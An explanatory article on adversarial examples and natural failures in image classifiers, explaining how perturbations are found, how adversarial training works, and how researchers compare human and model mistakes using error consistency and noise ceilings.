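# Comparing human and AI mistakes to test whether models see and reason like people

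## What are adversarial examples and other failure cases?

Researchers compare human and machine mistakes to find out whether a computer model that does a task as well as people also does it the way people do. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) reports that people and standard recognition networks are both about 96% accurate on ordinary photographs, but equal scores don't show that they use the same strategy. Two sorting programs, for example, can put a list in the same order by different steps. Researchers therefore look at the inputs that the model, the person or both get wrong. Some of these inputs occur naturally. Others are adversarial examples, which someone has deliberately constructed to make a model give a wrong answer.

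### From pixels to probabilities

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, is therefore a list of 150,528 numbers. An image classifier is a function that turns such a list into a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

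The usual classifier is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple arithmetic with adjustable multipliers called weights. Engineers train it on one photograph after another, adjusting the weights slightly so that the correct class gets more probability. The last layer produces one score per class. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 100%, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The class with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. In an example from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), the widely used network ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a cat as "tabby cat" with 71.1% probability, "grey fox" with 17.3% and "Siamese cat" with 3.3%.

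A feature is a property of the input that a model or a person uses to reach a judgement. For models, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature more precisely as any function that takes in an image and returns a number, such as how "furry" the image is. The paper's simplified classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and picks one of two classes by the sign of the total. Training favours whatever predicts the label, so a faint pixel pattern that no person would notice can be as useful to the model as ears and a tail if it predicts the class equally well. Shape bias measures one difference in the features that people and models use. It is the share of decisions that follow an object's shape when shape and texture point to different classes, as in an image of a cat's outline filled with elephant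 skin.

### How to find a perturbation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described adversarial examples in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered a varied set of photographs too slightly for people to notice, and the network AlexNet then labelled every one "ostrich".

The search turns training around. In training, the images stay fixed and the weights change; here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Call the image $x$, the change $d$, and the wrong class that the attacker wants the target. The attacker solves

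$$\min_d \; -\log P(\text{target} \mid x + d) \quad \text{while} \quad \|d\| \le \epsilon .$$

The negative logarithm is a penalty that shrinks as the network gives the target a higher probability. The penalty is 4.6 at a probability of 1%, 0.7 at 50%, and 0.01 at 99%. The limit $\epsilon$, called the perturbation budget, is the largest change the attacker may make.

The attacker uses gradient descent. For each of the 150,528 numbers, the attacker computes how fast the penalty would rise if that number rose a little; one backward pass through the network gives all these slopes. The attacker then moves every number a small step in the direction that lowers the penalty, brings any number that has changed by more than the limit back to the limit, and repeats the process. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) used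 steps of 2 on the 0–255 scale and, in its main condition, a limit of 32. A value that began at 100 could thus end anywhere between 68 and 132, and needed at least 16 steps to reach either end.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which can fool a network in a single step. The attacker calculates once how changing each input value would affect the network's error, then changes every value by the maximum amount allowed in the direction that increases the error. In the paper's best-known example, a network mistook a panda for a gibbon after a change too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store.

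Tiny changes can fool a model partly because it has so many inputs. If a model adds up $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, and every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by $\epsilon m n$. With 150,528 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, weights of size 0.01 and a change of 1/255 to each input, the sum moves by about 5.9. In a two-class model, that multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by more than 350. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by about 0.015. Deep networks are not plain sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like sums for the same reasoning to apply. Szegedy and colleagues found a gap between chosen and random changes when they tested a network on handwritten digits. Random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable left the network with 51% accuracy,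 while tailored perturbations about a sixteenth as strong reduced it to zero.

### Measuring the budget

There are two standard measures of a perturbation's size. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single value. The L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary distance extended to many dimensions.

Suppose an image has only four values, and they change by 3, −4, 0 and 0. The L-infinity size of the change is 4, and the L2 size is √(9 + 16) = 5. If all four values change by 3 instead, the L-infinity size drops to 3, but the L2 size rises to 6. A limit on L-infinity size therefore allows a faint change everywhere, whereas a limit on L2 size allows a strong change to a few values if the rest barely change.

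When pixel values run from 0 to 1, the usual L-infinity budgets are 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. The usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. A perturbation that shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an L2 size of 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget.

These budgets stand in for the judgement that the picture still shows the same thing. Adversarial examples can be visible, and Elsayed and colleagues stress that their definition also allows them to fool people. If it didn't, experiments couldn't test whether they do. The definition does require a mistake, and for a perturbed photograph, Elsayed and colleagues count any answer that differs from the label people gave the clean original. This convention works only if the perturbation is too small to change what the picture shows.

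### Known models and unknown ones

The search described so far is a targeted attack, which succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong answer. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do, so the attacker just has to lower the probability of the correct class. Targeted attacks are more useful for comparing models with people because researchers can test whether people make the same specific mistake as the model, not just whether they make a mistake.

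Both kinds need the model's slopes, and hence its weights. Attackers who lack them can build the adversarial example on a model they do have, the surrogate, and then try it on the unknown one. Success on the unknown model is called transfer. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, measured how much less often an attack succeeds on models it wasn't built on. They ran the many-step version of the sign method, untargeted, on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. It fooled ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of images, the older network VGG-16 on 36.5%, and a vision transformer, whose internal design is very different, on 7.5%. Attacks designed to transfer do far better, and one that first fine-tunes the surrogate fooled the same transformer on 75.3% of images.

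Another remedy is to attack several models together. Elsayed and colleagues optimised each image against ten networks and, for their main condition, kept only images that fooled all ten. Their attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time against two networks not used in the optimisation, depending on the type of picture and the condition. Nobody can compute gradients through a brain, so attacks on people have to be made on networks and then transferred. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that perturbations made for networks also bias people's choices.

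### Fooling images and natural failures

An attacker can fool a model without starting from a photograph. People see no clear object in a fooling image, but a model labels it as one with high confidence. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) made such images with an evolutionary algorithm, which alters pictures at random and keeps those the network assigns the highest probability. Some looked like television static and others like regular patterns. The network put many of them in classes that people would not have named, with more than 99% confidence, and a second network classified some of the patterned images with equal confidence.

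Models also fail on photographs that nobody has altered. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) gathered 7,500 such photographs, called ImageNet-A, by filtering out those that were easy for a machine. For dragonflies, they downloaded 81,413 pictures, and two ResNet-50 networks failed on 8,925 of them. A second filter, which limited how often the same confusion could recur, left 1,452, from which people picked 80 clear ones by hand. ResNet-50's failures on the final set prove little, because the pictures were selected for them. But DenseNet-121, a network that had no role in the filtering, also got only about 2% right, against an estimated 90% for graduate students. Networks labelled pictures of one swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

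These photographs are natural failures rather than strictly adversarial examples, since nobody made them to deceive. Larger models and more data reduce failures on altered and unusual pictures, but slowly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) tested 36 vision models on six kinds of disturbance, including masks, image corruptions and changes of artistic style. It found that ten times more training data cut the failure rate by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger cut it by 13.4%.

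### Training against the attack

The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples made against it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one problem with two nested steps:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|d\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+d,\, y) \right]$$

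Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label, $L$ for the penalty on a wrong answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the training data. The inner step keeps the weights fixed and searches for the perturbation within the budget that maximizes the penalty. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the network answers correctly despite that perturbation. The inner step then runs again, because the old perturbation was chosen for the old weights. In practice, the inner step uses projected gradient descent, the same cycle of small moves and pull-backs that an attacker uses. This finds a very damaging perturbation, but not provably the worst one.

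A robust model is one whose answers stay stable under small perturbations, usually thanks to this procedure. Stability is a matter of degree. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports the best accuracies under attack from a public leaderboard whose newest entries date from 2024. They are 75.28% on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 and 62.12% on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 4/255. Robustness also lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. That ImageNet model gets 78.8% of them right, compared with 91% for the best ordinary model. Part of the gap comes from differences in design, but robust ImageNet models trail ordinary models of the same design by 8.5 points on average.

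### Four possible outcomes

Show one picture to a person and to a model, and each is either right or wrong.

| Who is wrong | Everyday example | Role in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A cat on a sofa; both answer "cat" | Weak evidence |
| Both | A hoverfly, striped like a wasp; both answer "wasp" | Shared mistake: may point to shared features |
| Only the model | An empty hummingbird feeder; the model answers "hummingbird" | Model-only mistake: may point to different features |
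| Only the person | A Norfolk terrier that the person takes for a Norwich terrier | Outside the basic test, but relevant to visual illusions |

The test relies on the second and third rows. If two observers are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on about 90% of pictures, so joint success is weak evidence that they see alike. The feeder example reflects a real tendency of networks, which Hendrycks and colleagues noticed while sorting their photographs.

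A mistake is shared only if the person and the model give the same wrong answer. If the person calls a hoverfly a wasp and the model calls it a teapot, the mistake is not shared. The trial-by-trial score in *Beyond accuracy* is looser, because Geirhos and colleagues record only whether each answer was correct. Fooling images are harder to sort into shared and model-only mistakes because they have no correct class. They count as model-only mistakes when a person who can give any answer reports seeing no object.

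## What can a shared or an unshared mistake show?

A shared mistake is evidence of shared features only if it is more likely when the person and the model share features than when they don't. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by 10. A ratio near 1 leaves the odds almost unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

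### When agreement is likely either way

Suppose a picture shows only a glowing orange curve, and a network confidently labels it "volcano". A person must choose between "volcano", "penguin", "piano" and "golf ball". Someone who relies on the same features as the network might pick "volcano" 95% of the time. Someone who relies on different features will still notice the orange, rule out the other three and pick "volcano" perhaps 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If the probability of shared features was 50% beforehand, agreement raises it to 51%.

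If the alternatives are instead "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can show an orange glow, the person with the network's features still picks "volcano" 95% of the time. Colour no longer helps the other person, who picks it 25% of the time. The ratio rises to 3.8, so agreement now raises the probability that a person has the network's features from 50% to 79%. Disagreement also becomes informative, since its ratio is 0.05/0.75, or one fifteenth, which lowers that probability from 50% to about 6%.

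*Humans can decipher adversarial images*, by Zhou and Firestone (2019), treated agreement on fooling images as a sign that people and networks prioritize similar features. The dispute over that conclusion is partly about which alternative labels people should be offered. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) varied the alternatives for ten fooling images. People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random, but 28.5% of the time when all four options shared the picture's obvious feature. Guessing would give 25%.

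Colour is a feature, and the network may well use it. But using colour to rule out a penguin is very different from using whatever features let the network pick "volcano" out of 1,000 classes. Anyone who claims that people and the network share features therefore has to say which ones, or at least how finely they separate the classes.

### Error consistency

A single picture seldom decides the matter, so researchers count mistakes over many pictures. Two accurate observers will agree often by luck alone, and error consistency measures how far they agree beyond that. Geirhos and colleagues compute it with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that psychologists and doctors also use to compare raters:

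$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Agreement here means that both observers are right or both are wrong. If two observers are each 80% accurate and their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pictures and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so expected agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 84% of pictures, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The table gives the counts for 100 pictures, with the counts expected from independent errors in brackets.

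| | Observer B right | Observer B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Observer A right | 72 (64) | 8 (16) |
| Observer A wrong | 8 (16) | 12 (4) |

The observers fail together on 12 pictures instead of 4. A kappa of 0 means that their errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and a kappa of 1 means that both fail on exactly the same pictures. A negative kappa means that their errors overlap less than they would by chance.

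Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, explain kappa by supposing that one observer copies the other's result, right or wrong, on some share of the pictures and answers independently on the rest. If both are equally accurate, kappa equals the share copied. In the example, copying on half of the 100 pictures produces 50 agreements, and independent answers agree on 68% of the other 50, or 34, for a total of 84.

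This simple reading fails when the accuracies differ. If a model is right on 95% of pictures and a person on 60%, they can agree on at most 65%. Kappa then can't exceed 0.15, even if the person also misses every picture that the model misses. If one observer makes no errors, kappa is 0 whatever the other does. A model can therefore look less human just because it is better at the task. Pairs of people usually have similar accuracies, so this limit on kappa affects them less than it affects pairs of a person and a model.

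The difficulty of the pictures can raise kappa. Suppose every observer gets the same 70 of 100 pictures right and the same 10 wrong, and has an even chance of being right on each of the other 20. Each observer is then about 80% accurate, any two agree on about 90 pictures, and kappa is about 0.69, although their errors on the 20 contested pictures are unrelated. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, found a similar pattern on ImageNet. Networks that differed in design or training had kappas of around 0.7 with one another. In a test of 11 very different networks, nearly all got the same 46.0% of pictures right and the same 11.5% wrong. When the researchers removed these easy and hard pictures, kappa fell towards zero for many pairs. A person and a model can both get a picture wrong simply because it is hard, so a high kappa is stronger evidence when it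 doesn't depend on such pictures.

Kappa also ignores which wrong answer an observer gave. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested vision-language models on a path-following task where the right answer was a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence in only 41.7% to 74.3% of cases, depending on the model. Klein and colleagues point to a variant of kappa that compares the answers themselves.

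The score is also noisy. To measure the noise, Klein and colleagues repeatedly draw a new set of trials at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recompute kappa each time. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. For the two observers in the table, the interval would run from about 0.33 to 0.67 with 160 pictures, the number of line drawings each person classified in the study by Geirhos and colleagues. With 1,000 pictures, it would run from about 0.43 to 0.57.

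Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%. When they reanalysed a benchmark of 52 networks, people were still more consistent with one another than with the networks, but every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. A report that one network's mistakes are slightly more human-like than another's therefore deserves little weight if it doesn't include intervals.

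### The noise ceiling

People disagree with one another, so no model could agree with all of them. The noise ceiling is the best score a model could reach in predicting people's answers, given this disagreement. If eight of ten people call a picture a frog and two call it a bird, a model that gives one answer can match at most eight of them.

To estimate the ceiling, researchers predict each participant's answers from everyone else's. For each picture, they check whether the majority answer of the other participants matches that person's answer, then average the match rate across participants. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), ten people judged each of 1,008 images in a forced choice between two classes. The majority of the other nine predicted the tenth person's answer 85.9% of the time. The 17 robust models that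 weren't used to make the images agreed with people on 67.3% of trials on average. That is 33 points below perfect agreement, which people don't reach either, and about 19 points below the ceiling.

The 85.9% is a lower bound, because nine people are a small sample and their majority can differ from that of a larger group. The problem is worst when answers split evenly. If five people say "frog" and five say "bird", the other nine always split five to four against the person set aside, so the prediction fails. Researchers got an upper bound of 88.1% by also counting that person's own answer, which makes the prediction slightly too good.

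The same method works for rankings. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) explains that averaging people's ranks, then ranking those averages, gives the highest possible average correlation with their individual rankings, so no model can do better on the same people. For brain recordings, *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes a method that predicts one recording from larger and larger groups of others, then extrapolates the results to an infinitely large group.

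For error consistency, researchers often use the average kappa between pairs of people as the ceiling. Athreya and Malladi (2026) did so in *More Accurate, Less Human*, using silhouettes classified by ten people. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, four reached the ceiling. A ceiling based on pairs is easier to reach than one based on a majority, because both people in a pair make their own slips. In the data of Reznik and colleagues, pairs of participants agreed 81.3% of the time on average, compared with 85.9% for majority predictions. A model that captured the consensus could therefore score above the average pair of people.

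Estimating either kind of ceiling requires several people to judge the same image. *LAION-C* (2025) reports kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people on images unlike those the models were trained on. But it collected only one human answer per image, so its data can't show how much of the remaining gap a better model could close.

### When the picture itself has changed

One objection to the test is that a perturbation may change what a picture shows. If it makes a cat look like a dog, a person or model that answers "dog" hasn't made a mistake. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes a case from Elsayed and colleagues, who required their attack to succeed through a simulated retina. The perturbation that made networks label a cat as a dog added features that look doglike to people too. Dujmović and colleagues point to a fooling image labelled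 "chainlink fence" that does depict a chainlink fence.

Agreement on such pictures has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because any person or model that can recognise a dog or a fence would agree. Researchers can screen these pictures out by giving people unlimited time and letting them answer in their own words. If people still say "dog", then "dog" is now the correct label.

But the search that produced the picture was designed only to raise the networks' probability for "dog", not to draw something people would recognise. If the networks' features had nothing in common with people's, the search probably wouldn't have produced doglike shapes. The simulated retina weakens this argument somewhat, because it filters out patterns too fine for the eye and so limits the search to coarser ones.

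### Performance and competence

A mistake that only the model makes doesn't always mean the model lacks knowledge. Firestone borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. A native speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists tested infants by just showing them objects, the infants stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface.

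Tests with adversarial examples face a similar obstacle. A network receives exact numbers, but a person sees the image on a screen that may not reproduce a tiny perturbation, and the eye blurs fine detail. If the perturbation never reaches the person's visual system, the person will answer correctly whether or not people would use the pattern if they could see it. The likelihood ratio is then exactly 1, so the model-only mistake provides no evidence about shared features.

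This reasoning doesn't excuse every failure, as long as researchers name the obstacle, remove it and test again. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may be because of their vocal tracts. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, so he still differed from human children after the obstacle was removed.

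Good performance can mislead as well. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of a student who passes a test by cheating and an anxious student who fails despite knowing the subject. The paper argues that researchers use this distinction between performance and knowledge almost entirely to question language models' successes, and rarely their failures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such failure, in which a model may be unable to answer in the format a test requires, even though the probabilities it assigns to alternative continuations of the text reveal the relevant ability. The paper also warns that people may get instructions and practice trials for a task that models face without either.

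### Rules for a fair comparison

Firestone proposes three ways to even out such differences.

In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred pictures before an ordinary classifier processed them. Its error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37 without any retraining, so part of the gap between people and machines came from the sharpness of the input. The previous record, 0.31, belonged to Imagen, an image generator that researchers had turned into a classifier. Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail much as blurring does. This may explain why its errors were more human, which some had attributed to learning to generate images. The best blur roughly matches the filtering in human vision when a picture appears for only a fifth of a second, as it did in the human tests.

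A network trained on ImageNet must choose one of 1,000 labels, so it can't answer "some stripes that look a bit like a crossword puzzle". Researchers can make the tasks more alike by restricting people to labels from the same set. But this can bring back the problem of the orange curve, because a short list of options may make agreement likely for anyone.

A comparison can mislead if the task is fitted only to people or only to machines. Ullman and colleagues (2016) cropped photographs, or reduced their resolution, until most people could no longer recognise the object. At the step where recognition failed, the share of people who recognised the object fell by 0.71 on average, while the machine algorithms' accuracy on the same images fell by only 0.14. The researchers concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the algorithms lacked, but they had chosen the images by testing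 people. When Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) chose crops by testing a network instead, in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, the network's probability for the correct class fell by 0.99. The procedure guarantees some drop, because it stops when the probability falls below 50%, but not a drop from near certainty to almost zero.

Funke and colleagues also advise researchers to isolate the property they want to study, test whether a result holds under other conditions, and avoid assuming that the human way of solving a task is the only one. They recommend distinguishing a mechanism that is sufficient for a task from one that is necessary.

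Even a careful comparison supports conclusions only about the systems tested, as a dispute about judging whether two shapes are the same shows. Kim and colleagues (2018) found that networks of up to six layers had great trouble with such tasks, while a version with an attention mechanism did not. They concluded that feedback mechanisms like those in the human brain are probably important for this kind of reasoning. Firestone checked the result against the three rules, found no obstacle that could explain it, and judged the difference to be deep. But Funke and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-50, which has no feedback, on 28,000 examples, and it reached high accuracy on every same-different problem in the original test set. The small networks' failure was real, but it didn't show a limit of networks without feedback.

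### Same answers, same features, same process

The claim that a model sees like a person can mean three things. The model may give the same answers as people, including the same wrong ones. It may rely on the same features of the input. Or it may follow the same reasoning process, combining those features by the same steps. Evidence for one of these doesn't necessarily support the others.

A person and a model could give identical answers by different steps, just as two sorting programs can. Geirhos and colleagues therefore treat consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. The errors need to be consistent only up to the noise ceiling, because two people, or two runs of one model, also differ in their errors.

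An experiment by Funke and colleagues shows that a model can do as well as people on a task while using different features. The task was to tell whether a picture of scattered line segments contained a closed outline. People were right 88% of the time and a ResNet-50 almost always. But the network's accuracy fell to near chance when the researchers changed the width of the lines, which should hardly trouble a person. This suggests that the network had not learned to follow the line all the way round, which is probably what people do.

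The researchers then trained a second network that could use only small patches, 33 pixels wide, from the 256-pixel pictures. No such patch can show whether a large outline closes, yet this network was right almost 90% of the time. It used short segments with a loose end, which occurred only in pictures with an open outline. The ResNet-50 apparently didn't depend on that clue, because it still did well on pictures that obscured it, where the patch network failed. The task thus had at least three solutions, which accuracy alone couldn't distinguish.

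People and a model may also process different features in a similar way. Firestone suggests this possibility for the cropping experiments, in which people and the network needed different parts of a picture, but recognition collapsed suddenly in both. The sudden collapse is weak evidence of a similar process, since many different processes could produce it.

Sometimes people and a model make the same mistake, but other knowledge about them rules out a shared process. In the "rotating snakes" illusion, a still picture appears to turn, and Watanabe and colleagues (2018) found a similar effect in a neural network. Funke and colleagues argue that the mechanism must be different, because people see the illusion only when they blink or make small eye movements, and the network does neither.

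Shared mistakes can still be evidence despite these cases, but the cases affect which inputs researchers should choose. To learn which features people and models rely on, researchers can change one property of the input and see whose answers change. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) applies this logic to distorted pictures. If a distortion lowers a model's accuracy more than people's, the model probably relies more on the features that the distortion disrupts.

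Researchers can choose between two explanations of human vision by building a model of each and searching for controversial stimuli, which are inputs optimised to make the two models confidently disagree. At most one model can match a person's answer on such an input, whereas a photograph that both models label "cat" can't favour either one.

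## What inside a model does an adversarial example exploit?

A mistake that only the model makes may mean that it relies on features people don't use, but it doesn't show what those features are or why such a small change is enough. Researchers have proposed three main explanations. The first is that the perturbation alters faint patterns that predict the correct label but that people don't use. The second is that the network represents so many features in so little space that changing some of them disturbs others. The third is that the model uses features people also know, such as written words, but gives them too much weight or applies them in the wrong place.

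These accounts can all be true of the same model, but they imply different things about its mistakes. If an adversarial example exploits predictive patterns, the model has learned real information that people miss. If it exploits interference between stored features, the mistake is a side effect of compression and has little to do with what dogs or trucks look like. If the model misuses a familiar feature, it can share that feature with people and still give a different answer.

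### Predictive patterns that people don't use

Ilyas and colleagues divide features into robust and non-robust ones. Their definitions use a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. A feature $f$ is useful if its value tends to have the same sign as the label $y$, so that their product is positive on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0 .$$

It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has changed every image, within the budget, to make the feature as misleading as possible:

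$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|d\| \le \epsilon} \, y \cdot f(x+d)\Big] > 0 .$$

A useful but non-robust feature helps predict the correct class on unaltered images but can mislead the model once an attacker changes them. Suppose ear shape and a faint pixel pattern both score 0.8 on unaltered images. If the attacker can lower the ear-shape score by only 0.1, it stays at 0.7. If the pattern adds up tiny differences across thousands of pixels, the attacker might lower its score by 2, to −1.2, making the pattern evidence for the wrong class. Ordinary training treats the two features alike because it rewards only the score on unaltered images.

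These definitions don't show that real photographs contain useful non-robust features. To find out, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures in which, as far as possible, nothing else pointed to the assigned label:

1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. They picked a new class for each training photograph. In one version the choice was random. In the other it followed a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one on the list, so that cats became "deer" and deer became "dog".
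3. They ran a targeted attack of 100 steps on each photograph, with an L2 budget of 0.5, to make the ResNet-50 give the new class.
4. They replaced the correct label with the new class. To a person, the result was a collection of normal photographs with wrong labels.
5. They trained a new classifier on this collection alone, and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

They repeated the experiment with nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, and an L2 budget of 3.

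| Training data | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, with each class moved to the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the most striking, because a classifier that relied on visible shapes would have learned to call cats "deer" and got nearly every normal photograph wrong. The new classifier did much better, so the perturbations must have carried information about what real deer photographs contain.

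A companion experiment kept the robust features and removed the rest. The researchers took an adversarially trained network and recorded its final internal response to each photograph. Then they altered a different, randomly chosen photograph until it produced nearly the same response, and gave it the first photograph's label. A classifier trained normally on these altered photographs correctly classified 85.4% of normal photographs. Under attacks with an L2 budget of 0.25, its accuracy was 48.2%, compared with 4.5% for a classifier trained on the original data. Changing the training data alone therefore made a classifier more robust, but not as robust as adversarial training did. At a budget of 0.5, its accuracy was 21.9%, compared with 70.9% for an adversarially trained network.

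The account also explains why attacks transfer, since two networks that learn from similar photographs will probably pick up some of the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, and the designs that learned most from them were also the ones the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often.

### Are the patterns real features?

Several researchers who replied accept the results but dispute how much they explain. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks, and a classifier trained on them learns nothing useful about normal photographs. So some adversarial examples seem to be plain errors of one network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that non-robust features are one source of vulnerability.

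Gabriel Goh raised two other difficulties. The first is leakage: an attack towards "deer" might also make a photograph's robust features slightly more deer-like, and the new classifier could learn from that. Goh measured this effect with random labels and found that it could account for a small amount of accuracy. Leakage can't easily explain the results with the fixed rule, where the robust features point to the wrong answer. Goh also argued that the definition includes features that shouldn't count. If someone adds a useless, easily altered signal to a robust feature such as ear shape, the sum still predicts the label on average, but an attacker can reverse it. The sum therefore counts as a useful non-robust feature, even though its fragile part carries no information. Ilyas and colleagues reply that a classifier trained on such signals would have failed on normal photographs, so their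 experiment shows more than their definition requires.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a more damaging objection. It tested robust and non-robust features under four ways of training, including training with labels and self-supervised methods, in which a network learns from the pictures alone. Robust features were as useful as the original photographs under all four. Non-robust features taken from label-trained networks were largely useless to self-supervised ones. The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training rather than real features of the objects.

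Calling the patterns "real" can mean two things. The patterns do predict labels on photographs the network has never seen, which is all Ilyas and colleagues mean by "useful", and the objection doesn't challenge this. But if the patterns were also as much a part of deer as antlers are, networks trained in other ways should benefit from them too. They don't, which weakens the idea that people are missing something important about deer.

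### Too many features in too few dimensions

The second account concerns how a network stores features, whatever they are. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. A list of two numbers marks a point on a plane, and a list of 512 numbers marks a point in 512-dimensional space. Many researchers think that networks represent a feature as a direction in this space, so more evidence of the feature in the picture moves the point further in that direction.

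A plane has room for two directions at right angles, which don't affect each other. A third must overlap with at least one of them. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, and the resulting disturbance is called interference. To measure how strongly feature $j$ is present, the next layer can compare the point with that feature's direction $v_j$. If $a_i$ is the amount of evidence for feature $i$, the result is

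$$\text{readout}_j = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

The product $v_i \cdot v_j$ is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. Everything after $a_j$ is interference.

Suppose a network distinguishes birds, cats and trucks using only two dimensions. It stores "bird" as the direction (1, 0), "cat" as (0, 1) and "truck" as (0.6, 0.8), which lies between them. A picture with one unit of bird evidence and nothing else gives readouts of 1 for bird, 0 for cat and 0.6 for truck. The truck readout is spurious, but it is lower than the bird readout, so the network answers correctly.

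An attacker now wants the answer "truck". In a linear network like this one, as Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, prove, the most efficient attack changes the evidence for each feature in proportion to

$$v_i \cdot (v_{\text{truck}} - v_{\text{bird}}).$$

This gives −0.4 for bird, 0.8 for cat and 0.4 for truck, so the best way to turn the bird into a truck is to add twice as much cat as truck.

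| | Evidence before | Readout before | Evidence after | Readout after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Truck | 0 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.96 |

After the attack, the picture still contains more than four times as much evidence of a bird as of a truck, but the network classifies it as a truck. With three dimensions and three directions at right angles, the attacker could succeed only by making the truck evidence exceed the bird evidence, and "truck" would then be the correct label.

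The arrangement of the directions matters as well as their crowding. If the three directions were 120 degrees apart, evidence for cat would lower the bird and truck readouts equally, and the class with the most evidence would always have the highest readout.

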